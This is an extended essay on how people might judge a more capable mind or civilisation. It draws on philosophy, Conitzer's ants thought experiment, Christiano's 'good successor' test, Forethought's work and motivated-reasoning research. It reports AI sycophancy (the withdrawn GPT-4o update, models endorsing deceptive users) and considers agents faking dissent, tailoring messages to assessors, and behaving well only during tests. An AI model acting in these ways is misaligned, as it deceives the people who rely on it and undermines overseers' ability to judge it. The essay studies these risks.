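In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that if almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures clearly prefers one, that one is better. A pig may disagree with Socrates about how to live, but it knows only a pig's life. By this test, Joe should take Galaxy Joe's advice, since only Galaxy Joe has lived both lives.

The experience machine is a counterexample. Robert Nozick's original version, from 1974, can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. In Carlsmith's version, the machine produces bliss, and its users routinely come to think that nothing else is as good, because their brains receive such a strong reward. You care about things besides pleasure, but you know that the machine would convert you too. Its users have lived both with and without it, and they prefer the machine. They may have discovered how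 good bliss is, or they may be happily addicted.

Mill knew that some people who have enjoyed higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He replied that these people have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, a capacity he compared to a tender plant that is easily killed. He may be right, but his reply requires us to decide which changes are losses before we decide whose preference counts. Joe and Galaxy Joe, for example, could disagree about whether Galaxy Joe has lost the capacity to enjoy puppies or has outgrown them.

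Some lives may also be impossible to know from the inside while knowing the alternatives. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel gave the example of an Amish life whose character depends partly on not knowing what other lives are like. Someone who remembered living many other lives could not experience that life as an Amish person does.

### Giving the judge all the facts

Facts can correct some mistakes about what to pursue. In Carlsmith's example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he found out, he would stop caring about it in this way. The information would help because Alfred already knows that he wants a real puppy to be happy.

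Information helps much less when people's aims conflict. Someone could know every fact about a situation and still be torn between honesty and kindness.

Acquiring the information can also change a person in ways they would see as damage beforehand but as progress afterwards. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic, and an altruist learns that it would convert them too. Full information seems to include knowing the novel's contents, so the fully informed altruist would be an egoist and would probably regard the change as an insight. The altruist has no obvious reason to accept that view now.

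The order of learning may matter as well. Suppose another book turns readers into committed altruists, and reading either book first makes people immune to the other. Two copies of the same person could read both books in different orders and end up with the same information but opposite values, so there would be two answers to what that person would want if they knew everything.

### Asking whether the persuasion would have worked for anything

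Another test is to examine how somebody's values changed. If a speaker could have converted you to any values at all, your conversion is no evidence for your new values. The same is true of conversion by a pattern of flashing pixels that could make people believe anything.

Some changes fail this test even though they seem harmless. People grow attached to the town and family they were raised in, and would have grown just as attached to a different town and family, but few of us think this means we were brainwashed.

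The test also allows changes that seem suspect. The egoist novel converts its readers because of its message, and a different message in the same style might convert nobody. The novel therefore passes the test, but the altruist still has reason to avoid reading it.

An assessor could ask the agent to argue for opposite values to two separate groups of volunteers. This test is better at detecting manipulation than at ruling it out. If the agent converted both groups, neither conversion would be strong evidence for the values it argued for. If it converted only one, the assessor would have ruled out one kind of manipulation, but the agent might still be exploiting a weakness in the volunteers' judgment that makes them easier to persuade of one side.

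### Taking small steps

Perhaps Joe could judge Galaxy Joe in stages rather than all at once. Lohmar's *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers* (2021) describes how people prepare for difficult moral decisions, such as whether to accept a job they have doubts about. They gather facts, compare similar cases, look for bias in their own thinking and talk to people they respect. They expect this to make their future self a better judge, and afterwards they can often identify what their earlier self got wrong, such as an important consideration they had missed. Lohmar then imagines giving an ordinary person a moral philosopher's advantages one at a time: more time to think, then access to the literature, then critical colleagues. He argues that each addition should make the person's moral beliefs more accurate.

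One approach is to reach a much wiser self through many small improvements, with each stage approving the next. Each stage must give its approval before the change, because approval afterwards is too easy to get. Someone brainwashed by a cult, for example, may sincerely say they have seen the light. Each stage may be able to judge its successor well if that successor is only slightly more capable.

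But small approved steps can add up to a large drift. Suppose a person's values are a compass direction, and the best world they could make for themselves is worth 100 to them. An equally capable person whose values point θ degrees away would make a world worth 100 × cos θ to the first person. Now suppose each stage's values turn one degree further in the same direction, and each stage is 1% better than the one before at getting what it wants. Looking one step ahead, each stage approves its successor because it expects the successor to make a world about 0.98% better than it could make itself (1.01 × cos 1° ≈ 1.0098).

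| Steps taken | Worth of the resulting world to the self that made it | Worth to the original person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 135 | 117 |
| 60 | 182 | 91 |
| 90 | 245 | 0 |
| 120 | 330 | −165 |

The original person would do best to stop after about 30 steps. But the self at step 30 has just as much reason to take another step as the original had at the start, and the self at each stage is right, by its own values, that the next step is an improvement. After 90 steps, the original person gets nothing they want, and after 120 they get a world far worse than nothing.

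The drift is this large because every step turns in the same direction. If each step turned one degree left or right at random, the values after 90 steps would typically be only nine or ten degrees from where they started, and the original person would value the resulting world at about 240. An assessor should therefore look for anything that could push every step in one direction, such as an adviser who proposes all the steps and has an interest in where they lead.

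The original person could also keep a veto over every step. This helps while they understand what they are approving, but eventually they would face somebody like Galaxy Joe. A large change in values does not prove that the process went wrong. Many people in 1700 would have been appalled to learn that their descendants would abolish slavery and let women vote, but most of us regard both changes as progress.

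Another precaution is to compare several idealised selves that developed along different routes. If they all wanted the same thing, the order in which each had learned things would be unlikely to explain it. Carlsmith expects that few of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so even selves that disagreed about a lot could agree to rule some things out. But he also suggests that an idea might be so infectious that every version of him would adopt it on the way to full information, in which case their agreement would be a shared error.

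Carlsmith doesn't think any such process can decide the matter for him. He treats his possible selves as advisers and thinks that choosing how far to listen to them partly creates his values. He would be strongly inclined to trust a version of himself that could travel anywhere and observe anything but was not much cleverer than he is. He would trust the advisers less as they became more alien.

### What we must share with a mind we can interpret

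If we can understand a mind at all, there may be a limit to how alien it can be. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose the speaker says the same word whenever a rabbit runs past. An interpreter can guess that the word means "rabbit" only by assuming that the speaker believes a rabbit is there. Without some limit on what the speaker might believe, the word could mean anything. The interpreter therefore has to assume that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards.

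Davidson extended the principle of charity from what people believe to what they want. He wrote that someone trying to make sense of another person will look for an interpretation that makes that person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

If Davidson is right, people at home who can interpret the distant mind's messages must have a lot in common with it. To understand that it wants to protect its machines, they have to assume it believes that the machines exist, that some things would damage them, and that damage would make them work less well. They also have to see how these beliefs could give it a reason to act.

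Two minds can agree about nearly everything and still differ over something important. A swindler and his victim agree about what money is, what it buys and how much is in the bank, but they disagree about who should have it. Likewise, a mind could share a million of our beliefs, and we would have no trouble interpreting it, yet it could be indifferent to suffering.

Interpreters who follow the principle also look for the most sensible reading they can find. They would do this whether a mind's values were good or bad, so finding a sensible reading is weak evidence about those values. A clever agent can also make its messages easier to read sensibly by tailoring them to its readers.

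A mind we can't interpret may still have aims. Davidson thought that if we could never translate a creature's supposed speech, we would have no good reason to call it speech. In 1986 Thomas Nagel replied by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them could argue, as Davidson does, that the idea of concepts beyond their grasp makes no sense. They would be wrong, because ordinary adults have such concepts. So Joe's failure to understand what the mirrors compute doesn't show that there is nothing to understand.

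### When humans are the more capable minds

People can't give an example of an option that no person could think of. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, gets round this by imagining that ants had somehow made humans serve their interests, as the ants themselves conceive of them. He wants to know what it would take for people to direct a superintelligent AI successfully. His ants are giving instructions, not assessing humans, but to decide what humans may do they would have to judge which human actions are good. He describes the results in seven short memoirs by the humans who serve them, which include these cases:

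| What the ants allow or reward | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks they understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, because the humans never studied disease |
| Anything that gives humans the satisfaction of killing anteaters near colonies | Humans breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies to kill them |
| Information but no action | Humans can tell ants where the food is, but can't explain infection to them |
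| Actions that ants can recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal, and colonies collapse |
| Anything that leaves the ant hills unchanged | Humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect ants on Earth, who can never leave |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood | A council of humans argues about what that is |

The antifungal could save the colonies, while the anteater farms are, by the ants' own standards, worse than having no humans at all. We can tell the two apart because we understand them, but the ants can't. If they forbade everything they couldn't understand, they would lose the antifungal, and if they trusted humans with all of it, they might get the farms. An assessor in the ants' position should not treat its failure to understand a more capable mind as a sign that the mind has found an insight or that it has gone wrong.

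The ants could still notice some results. If the humans used the antifungal, colonies that would have died would survive. Ants already care about their colonies' survival, so they can judge this intervention by its effects.

Results can't be used to judge a more capable mind's values when it wants to give the ants something they have never wanted. In the last memoir, the council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop quickly. The humans build spaceships for them. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what the ants would want, because ants that could understand the offer would have to be very different from real ants. The council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants. Joe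 has the same reason to wonder whether Galaxy Joe's enthusiasm for the mirrors is any evidence of what Joe wants.

The comparison with ants may exaggerate the gap between people and the minds they will have to judge. People, unlike ants, can ask questions and spend generations working something out. Conitzer considers the possibility that with enough time and help, people could learn to follow a superintelligent AI's reasons, at least well enough to take a useful part in its decisions. But he sees no reason to be confident that people could eventually understand everything important. He suggests that quantum physics may be an example of something they can't fully understand, since they still lack a good intuitive understanding of it after a century of work.

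He also thinks a lot depends on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If it is true, a far more capable mind is more likely than we are to work them out, and might then act on them. If it is false, there are no such facts to guide the agent, and unintended bad consequences will probably be harder to avoid. But even realism might not reassure everyone. Conitzer asks what we would do if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. An assessor who was sure that the agent knew right from wrong would still have to decide whether to go along with such a plan.

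## Judging whether a more capable civilisation is doing well

Suppose the distant mind has multiplied, and its messages now describe a civilisation with billions of members. The people at home still want to know whether things are going well, which could now mean that the civilisation is achieving its own aims, that it is good for its members, or that it is good by standards the assessor could endorse. Any one of these can be false while another is true.

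Sparta achieved its aims but was terrible for most of the people in it. Its citizens wanted the best army in Greece and had it for about two centuries. The helots who farmed their land, and greatly outnumbered them, lived as serfs whom Spartans could kill without being punished.

Japan failed by the aims its government held in 1941, because it lost the war and the empire it wanted in Asia. But thirty years later the Japanese were richer, freer and longer-lived than ever before.

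Suppose ten million people live in comfort because they own a billion conscious digital servants, whose misery they have never thought to measure. This civilisation is good for its members if only the owners count as members, but few assessors could endorse it.

As with a single mind (see Section 1), high capability is a reason to expect success only in the first sense. The reason is weaker for a civilisation because people can all pursue what they want and together produce a result that nobody chose, as countries do in an arms race. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, warns that this could happen even if nearly everyone held the same moral view.

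### Reading the signs

The civilisation reports rapid growth, major scientific results, little conflict, contented members and open dissent. To judge how strong each report is as evidence, the assessor has to ask how likely it would be if the civilisation were doing badly, which depends on what has gone wrong. The civilisation might be collapsing. It might be manufacturing contentment by shaping what its members want or by punishing complaints. Or it might contain nobody who can benefit from its success.

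The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the last case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, comparing it to a Disneyland without children. He imagined a highly advanced society, full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth, that contained no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare mattered.

In this table, "going well" means good for the members and good by standards the assessor could endorse. The percentages are guesses that illustrate the reasoning. The last column is the first figure divided by the average of the other three.

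| Sign | Going well | Nobody to benefit | Manufactured contentment | Falling apart | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Major scientific results | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 |
| Little conflict | 80% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Members say they are content | 90% | 60% | 90% | 20% | 1.6 |
| Open dissent | 80% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 2.7 |

Growth and science are just as likely in Bostrom's society as in a good one, so we can't use them to tell the two apart. Peace is little better as evidence, because it may mean that people have what they need or that nobody is able to resist. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that extremely stable institutions could pursue any of a wide variety of values, so a century without a revolution would be unsurprising under either a good constitution or a permanent tyranny.

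Suppose the assessor starts with a 50% chance that the civilisation is going well and divides the rest equally among the three bad cases. Multiplying the ratios for the first four signs gives about 4, which would raise the assessor's confidence to 80%. But this counts the same evidence several times, because each sign is mostly evidence that the civilisation isn't falling apart. If the signs are independent within each case, the correct ratio for all four together is 1.8, and the assessor should be 65% confident. Nearly all of the remaining 35% falls on the two bad cases that look fine from outside.

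Dissent is stronger evidence in combination with the other signs than alone. Adding it raises the combined ratio from 1.8 to 10, and the assessor's confidence to 91%. People also complain openly in a society that is falling apart, but the other four signs already make collapse very unlikely. In a rich, inventive and peaceful society, open criticism is probably a sign that people are free to criticise.

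If the civilisation would send the same five reports whether or not it was doing well, they are not evidence either way (see Section 2). A clever agent would know that dissent is the sign most worth faking. Real dissent may also be short-lived. In 1957 Mao Zedong's government encouraged people to criticise it, then branded roughly half a million of them "rightists" and punished them. The assessor should ask what happened to earlier critics and whether their criticism changed anything.

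### Contentment that fits the circumstances

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen gave an example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought this was because the widows had learned to expect so little that they no longer saw their condition as something to complain about, not because they were healthier.

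Secret ballots protect people who are afraid to complain, but they would not have helped here, because the widows were presumably sincere. A more advanced civilisation could take the process much further. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that people might one day engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are tragically mediocre compared with what was possible. People designed this way would say they were content whether their lives were good or poor.

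Adaptation is not always a bad sign, since people may be better off for giving up an impossible ambition. An assessor can check whether contentment changes with conditions. If members were exactly as content during a plague as before and after it, the assessor can learn very little from their contentment about how they are living. If their contentment fell during the plague and recovered later, it responds to at least some changes in their conditions.

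### Who cannot write home

The people who write the reports may be those who have done well. The dead can't write them, and neither can anyone the writers exclude or silence. In May 1944 the SS deported about 7,500 people from the Theresienstadt ghetto to Auschwitz, partly to make it look less crowded. In June it led a Red Cross delegate along a prepared route past freshly painted buildings. He wrote a favourable report, and the people who could best have corrected it had already been deported.

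Even an honest survey does not show whether those it leaves out are content. Suppose 95% of a civilisation's citizens are content, but there are also nine digital servants for every citizen and nobody has surveyed the servants. Between 9.5% and 99.5% of all members could then be content.

Forethought argues that much past progress against cruelty and discrimination happened because the victims protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't organise like this, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. A civilisation could also design digital minds that never complain about their servitude, and even enjoy it, but keeping them in servitude might still be wrong. People who never exist can't complain either, though on some moral views an unlived happy life is a loss.

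An assessor can ask for a census of every kind of being the civilisation has made or controls, with births, deaths and departures, and check that the figures add up. If the census shows that the population fell by a billion in a decade when births exceeded deaths and nobody left, some beings are unaccounted for.

### How it would treat strangers

In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, suggested looking at how a civilisation would treat outsiders. He wanted to know which AI systems would be good successors to humanity even if they did not share our aims. He counted an AI as a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an AI that tries to do what people want.

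His example was deliberately implausible. People simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then test whether that civilisation, if it faced the same choice, would hand control to simulated strangers rather than risk extinction. If it would, they give it control of the real world. The reasoning resembles the golden rule. If many civilisations face this choice, and similar ones tend to choose alike, then our trusting considerate strangers makes it more likely that others would trust beings like us. Decision theorists disagree about how far one civilisation's choice can count as influencing another's.

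Christiano also warned that a being may deserve our concern because it can suffer, and still have aims that would be worthless if achieved. He worried that compassionate people would slide from caring about an AI's welfare to being happy with whatever it chose to do, which is close to the successionism discussed in Section 9. He thought comparing future AIs to corporations was just as accurate as the common comparison to our children, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe to maximise something like profit.

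The test has to look for more than generosity. A civilisation that would give control to anyone would in effect be giving it to a civilisation chosen at random. If only a fifth of civilisations would use control well, the chance of a good result would be one in five. The testers therefore need a civilisation that would examine strangers carefully before giving them control. To predict whether it would, they have to predict how it would judge others, who may be making the same judgement about still others.

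Simulating everything would not solve this. One critic of the proposal pointed out that a perfect simulation of a civilisation must include any simulations it runs, so it needs at least as much computing power as the whole civilisation. Only a civilisation with more computing power than its candidates could examine them this way. Christiano replied that the testers could show the candidates a mocked-up result, because simulating a person who believes they have seen the output of an enormous computation takes little more computing power than simulating the person. The critic answered that the testers would still be guessing how an alien society behaves in a situation they could not reproduce, which might be as hard as building a well-behaved AI.

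There are other objections. The candidates might realise they were in a test and behave well until it was over. They might build a dangerous AI of their own. And a civilisation could be considerate to strangers while doing nothing of value with its own resources. Christiano was very unsure how much to expect from good successors. He guessed that they could recover about 25% of the value people would lose by building AI with the wrong aims, but said more thought might lower this to 0% or raise it above 90%.

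People cannot simulate a civilisation far larger than their own, but they can ask how it has treated weaker beings when it did not expect anyone to find out, especially beings that could neither reward nor harm it. Its kindness to the people judging it is weaker evidence if it wants something from them.

### What earlier centuries would have made of ours

We can partly check judgements like these against history. Suppose a villager in 1700 had received a report on our century. Nearly half of all children died before the age of 15 in the villager's time, and fewer than one in twenty do today. The villager would have recognised this as an enormous improvement without any modern ideas.

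Other reports about our world would mislead people from the past. An Ice Age hunter who heard that hardly anyone now hunts or gathers food would conclude that we were starving. That would mistake a means for an end, and learning about farming would correct the error. A report of cheap meat would mislead the villager differently, because it sounds like simple good news. By Forethought's figures, factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of farmed animals may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A villager who had never considered whether a chicken's life could go badly would not know to ask how we produced the meat.

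Sometimes the standard an assessor needs does not exist yet. *The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Gregory of Nyssa, a small-town bishop who in 379 CE made the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery. Almost everyone ignored him. A generation later, the far more influential Augustine still treated slavery as part of the divine order, and more than 1,200 years passed before others took up Gregory's idea. Nielsen argues that Gregory came up with a view nobody had thought of before, rather than choosing among existing ones.

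Nielsen's main modern example is giving a kidney to a stranger. A 1971 psychiatry paper described the idea as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". In 1999 an American nurse, Joyce Roush, gave one of hers to a 13-year-old boy she had never met, and more than 50 people called the hospital to volunteer. Several thousand people have now done something similar, though some still object to it. A psychiatrist in 1971 who read that thousands of people in a future society had each given a kidney to a stranger might have suspected coercion or mental illness.

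People invent new evils too. Nielsen discusses Aristotle's argument that some people are slaves by nature, and Hannah Arendt's view that the Nazis invented a new kind of crime, the attempt to destroy an entire people. If the distant civilisation reports a practice nobody at home has imagined, its novelty alone is not evidence for or against it.

The historical check has a serious flaw, because we judge the villager's answers by our own values. Forethought points out that modern values formed ours, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. If Germany had won the Second World War, people today might be celebrating a different kind of progress. We also disagree about the present. A strict opponent of abortion sees over 70 million wrongful deaths a year, an environmentalist sees the destruction of the natural world, and many socialists see a system built on exploitation. By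 later standards, people have often misjudged societies, but history can't show that those standards are right.

### How a happy society could miss most of what matters

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how much could be wrong with a society that nearly everyone would call a success. They describe a "common-sense utopia" where a hundred billion people live at any one time, all very happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Science advances, bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer.

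The members of a more capable civilisation might never notice a serious flaw in it. They might treat digital minds as property, or give them full voting rights and so hand control to a fast-growing majority that cared nothing for what was valuable in human life. They might fill their world with beings in constant bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or spend their resources on knowledge and friendship when only conscious experience matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view, and they do not claim to know which of these choices would be mistakes.

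One flaw can greatly reduce a society's value if that value is more like a product than a sum. Suppose we score a society from 0 to 1 on each of five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores to get its value. A society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is only 0.07. If the scores are independent and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a society better than three-quarters of possible societies has a value of 0.034, and one better than 999 in 1,000 has a value of 0.48. On this model, an assessor learns little from excellent reports on four factors until they know about the fifth. This is only a toy model, though, and if the factors added up instead, excellence in one could make up for failure in another.

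Size could matter even more, because on some moral views value is proportional to the resources a society uses well. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that our descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views a perfect society that never left the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what was possible. Other views limit how much good a civilisation can add. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most of these views are still hard to satisfy, partly because on many of them even a tiny proportion of bad things would cancel much of the good.

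Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion depends heavily on how they measure value. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach. A future is not mostly great if it would be better to toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who would refuse to risk the common-sense utopia's hundred billion happy lives on that toss must think that utopia is already mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral theory on which a mostly great future is easy to reach.

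A civilisation can also do well while missing most of what was possible. One that achieved 5% of its potential might still be a far better place to live than any that has existed so far. An assessor should judge whether a civilisation is good separately from how much better it could have been.

### Whether long reflection would put things right

A far more capable civilisation has probably thought about values for much longer than we have. That is little reassurance if, as Forethought suspects, long reflection doesn't lead everybody to the right answer. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People today agree as much as they do partly because things like health and money are useful for almost any purpose. Once a civilisation has plenty of both, its members have to decide what to use them for, and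 they may disagree.

If there are moral facts, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who decided that only happiness mattered would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kind of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

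Wealth might help, because rich people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves and may spend the rest on others. Forethought thinks this argument has some force but finds little support for it among today's billionaires. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants may also have no limit. A person might value 2,000 blissful years of life twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as people now collect coins.

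Forethought is more hopeful about trade. A small minority that cared about the right things could bargain for them. For example, people who wanted a common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who wanted as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But bargaining also invites threats. Someone who did not care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who did care handed over their resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the value created by trade.

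MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments persuaded him to raise his estimate to nearly 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5% to 10%. A guest post in Forethought's newsletter goes further, arguing that people should hand major decisions to AIs capable of moral reflection. It addresses the worry that the result might be alien to human values by arguing that the future is likely to fall well short of its potential by default. Even if that is true, it does not show that an alien future would be better.

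If Forethought is right about trade, an assessor can learn something from how the civilisation makes its decisions, even when its goods are too strange to judge. They can ask whether any of its members are trying to find out what is good and would change course if they found they were wrong, whether small minorities control resources of their own, and what happens to anyone who makes threats. They can also ask how many people hold power, since the fewer there are, the less likely it is that any of them has the right values. A civilisation may be able to explain these arrangements to people at home even if it can't explain the goals it uses them to pursue.

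## The pull towards accepting the favourable conclusion

People assessing a distant mind that grew out of their own community would like it to be doing well, because its success would reflect well on them. This can lead to motivated acceptance, which means accepting a conclusion on weaker evidence than you would otherwise demand because you want it to be true. Motivated acceptance can make their verdict unreliable even if the mind is competent and completely honest.

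The conclusion that a distant, more capable agent is doing well is unusually easy to accept. It is comforting, and it flatters those who built the agent and those who left to join it. It also saves work, because nobody has to attempt a rescue, cut off supplies or stop taking the agent's advice. Events seldom contradict it, so people who wrongly accept it may never find out.

In economics lecture slides, Bénabou (2016) describes motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to costs, benefits and stakes. A person at home who is wrong about the distant mind loses almost nothing, because one opinion changes nothing, and feels the comfort of the belief at once. A committee deciding whether to send the mind half the harvest would have more reason to be careful.

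Higher stakes can also make people avoid finding out. Someone whose parent carries the gene for Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of having inherited it, and a genetic test can show whether they did. The economist Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the test, and that many of those who didn't were too optimistic about their chances. Similarly, an assessor who fears the answer may not ask the agent the question that matters most.

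### How people treat unwelcome results

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were testing them for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see if it turned green. The researchers told some people that green meant they had the deficiency and others that it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour. Those who hoped it would turn green waited much longer before accepting the result. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints this account from the psychologist Dan Gilbert.

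Ditto and Lopez asked people to judge a student's intelligence from cards that they turned over one at a time. People could stop whenever they had reached a firm conclusion. The information on the cards was damning, and people turned over more of them when they liked the student.

In both experiments, people reasoned about the evidence. Kunda (1990) argues in *The case for motivated reasoning* that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Epley and Gilovich (2016) likewise argue in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* that people don't simply believe what they want to believe, but have to reason their way there. According to the magazine article *This Article Will NOT Change Your Mind*, Gilovich thinks we ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome conclusion and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one.

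If Kunda is right, the tendency to accept conclusions we want to be true is more dangerous when we deal with a very capable agent. Someone who wants to believe that a failing project is succeeding may not be able to think of a good enough reason. The agent could supply one, even if it reported only true facts (Section 2).

### What it costs to recheck only the bad news

Suppose the assessor has a test that reads "good" 80% of the time when things are going well and 20% of the time when they are going badly. One "good" reading has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4, so it raises the assessor's confidence that things are going well from 50% to 80%.

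Now suppose the assessor accepts a good reading but repeats the test after a bad one, up to three tries, and keeps only the last reading. If things are going well, all three readings are bad only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so the assessor reaches a favourable verdict 99.2% of the time. If things are going badly, all three are bad 51.2% of the time (0.8³), so the assessor reaches a favourable verdict 48.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a favourable verdict is 99.2/48.8, or about 2. The assessor should be only 67% confident that things are going well, but will feel 80% confident if they forget that they repeated the test after bad readings.

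| Most tries allowed | Favourable verdict if things are going well | Favourable verdict if things are going badly | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 99% | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 |

In this example, the assessor takes each reading honestly and never ignores a good reason to doubt. Every decision to repeat the test might seem like ordinary care. If the assessor instead took three readings every time and went with the majority, a favourable verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 8.6.

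It is reasonable to recheck a bad reading, but a mistake to discard it. If the assessor began 95% confident that things were going well, one bad reading should lower that only to 83%, so the reading is probably a false alarm. But two bad readings followed by a good one have a combined ratio of ¼ × ¼ × 4, or ¼, so an assessor who reaches a favourable verdict on the third try has collected evidence against it.

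The calculation assumes that errors are independent from one try to the next. If a permanent fault in the test caused a bad reading, repeating the test would produce the same reading.

### Deciding who counts as an expert

People also apply uneven standards to their advisers. In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010) asked roughly 1,500 American adults to imagine that a friend planned to read a book about climate change, nuclear waste or gun laws and wanted to know whether its author seemed to be an expert. The author had a doctorate from one leading university, taught at another and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. The researchers varied whether the author described the risk as high or low.

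When the author described climate change as a serious risk, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him an expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualist values. When he called the evidence unsettled, the second group was more likely to accept him as an expert. This makes Goldman's advice to see what most experts think harder to follow (Section 1), because people who dismiss every expert they disagree with will always find that the remaining experts agree with them.

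A serious objection to reading this as bias is that Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern in readers who don't care which conclusion is true. Suppose one reader is 90% sure that the climate risk is high and another is 10% sure. Both think that an expert would get the answer right 90% of the time and a fraud 50% of the time. If the author says the risk is high, the first reader should multiply the odds that he is an expert by 1.64 and the second by 0.36. If both began at even odds, the first is now 62% confident that the author is an expert, and the second 26%.

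The strip experiment is open to the same objection. People who think the deficiency is rare and have heard that green means healthy expect the strip to turn green. When it doesn't, they have reason to suspect that the strip is slow. Edwards and Smith (1996) explain uneven scrutiny by prior beliefs. They note earlier proposals that people take arguments at face value when they fit what they already think, and look harder at those that don't.

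### An experiment that leaves nothing to learn

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment to separate wishes from prior beliefs. In one question, people read that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president. They then had to guess the 2016 figure, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low.

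Each person then got a message saying that the answer was above or below their guess. The message came at random from one of two sources, True News, which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong. The person had to judge which source had sent it. Suppose the message was "above". True News sends that when the answer is above the guess, and Fake News sends it when the answer is below. The person has just declared those two cases equally likely, so the message has a likelihood ratio of 1 and they should learn nothing about its source.

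Thaler analysed the answers of 987 Americans, who could earn a bonus for accuracy. On political questions, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News when it favoured their preferred party than when it didn't. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral topics fell in between. People also trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones, because their guesses were wrong in the direction they favoured and the false messages reinforced the error. A second experiment a year later confirmed the main results.

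A gap of 9 points could add up to a large error. If people gave welcome messages a 54.5% chance of being true and unwelcome ones 45.5%, they treated their own wishes as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten such pieces of evidence would have a combined ratio of about 6, enough to move someone from even odds to 86% confidence without their learning anything. Thaler did not test whether the effect builds up this way.

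Thaler lists three earlier experiments that found people respond more to good news than to bad, and five that did not. In those experiments the news was informative, and people tended to change their minds too little whether it was good or bad, which makes a small bias hard to detect. Thaler's design avoids this problem, but his main result concerns party politics, and nobody has run the experiment on people judging a mind they helped to create.

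### AI systems that tell people what they want to hear

An agent can exploit motivated acceptance simply by agreeing with people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it praised almost anything they said. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions, such as clicks on the thumbs-up button.

Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people giving advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher and trusted the flattering AI more.

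In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues found that people thought chatbots that agreed with their political views were unbiased, and chatbots that challenged those views were highly biased. An assessor who relies on whether an agent seems objective may therefore rate a flatterer above an honest critic.
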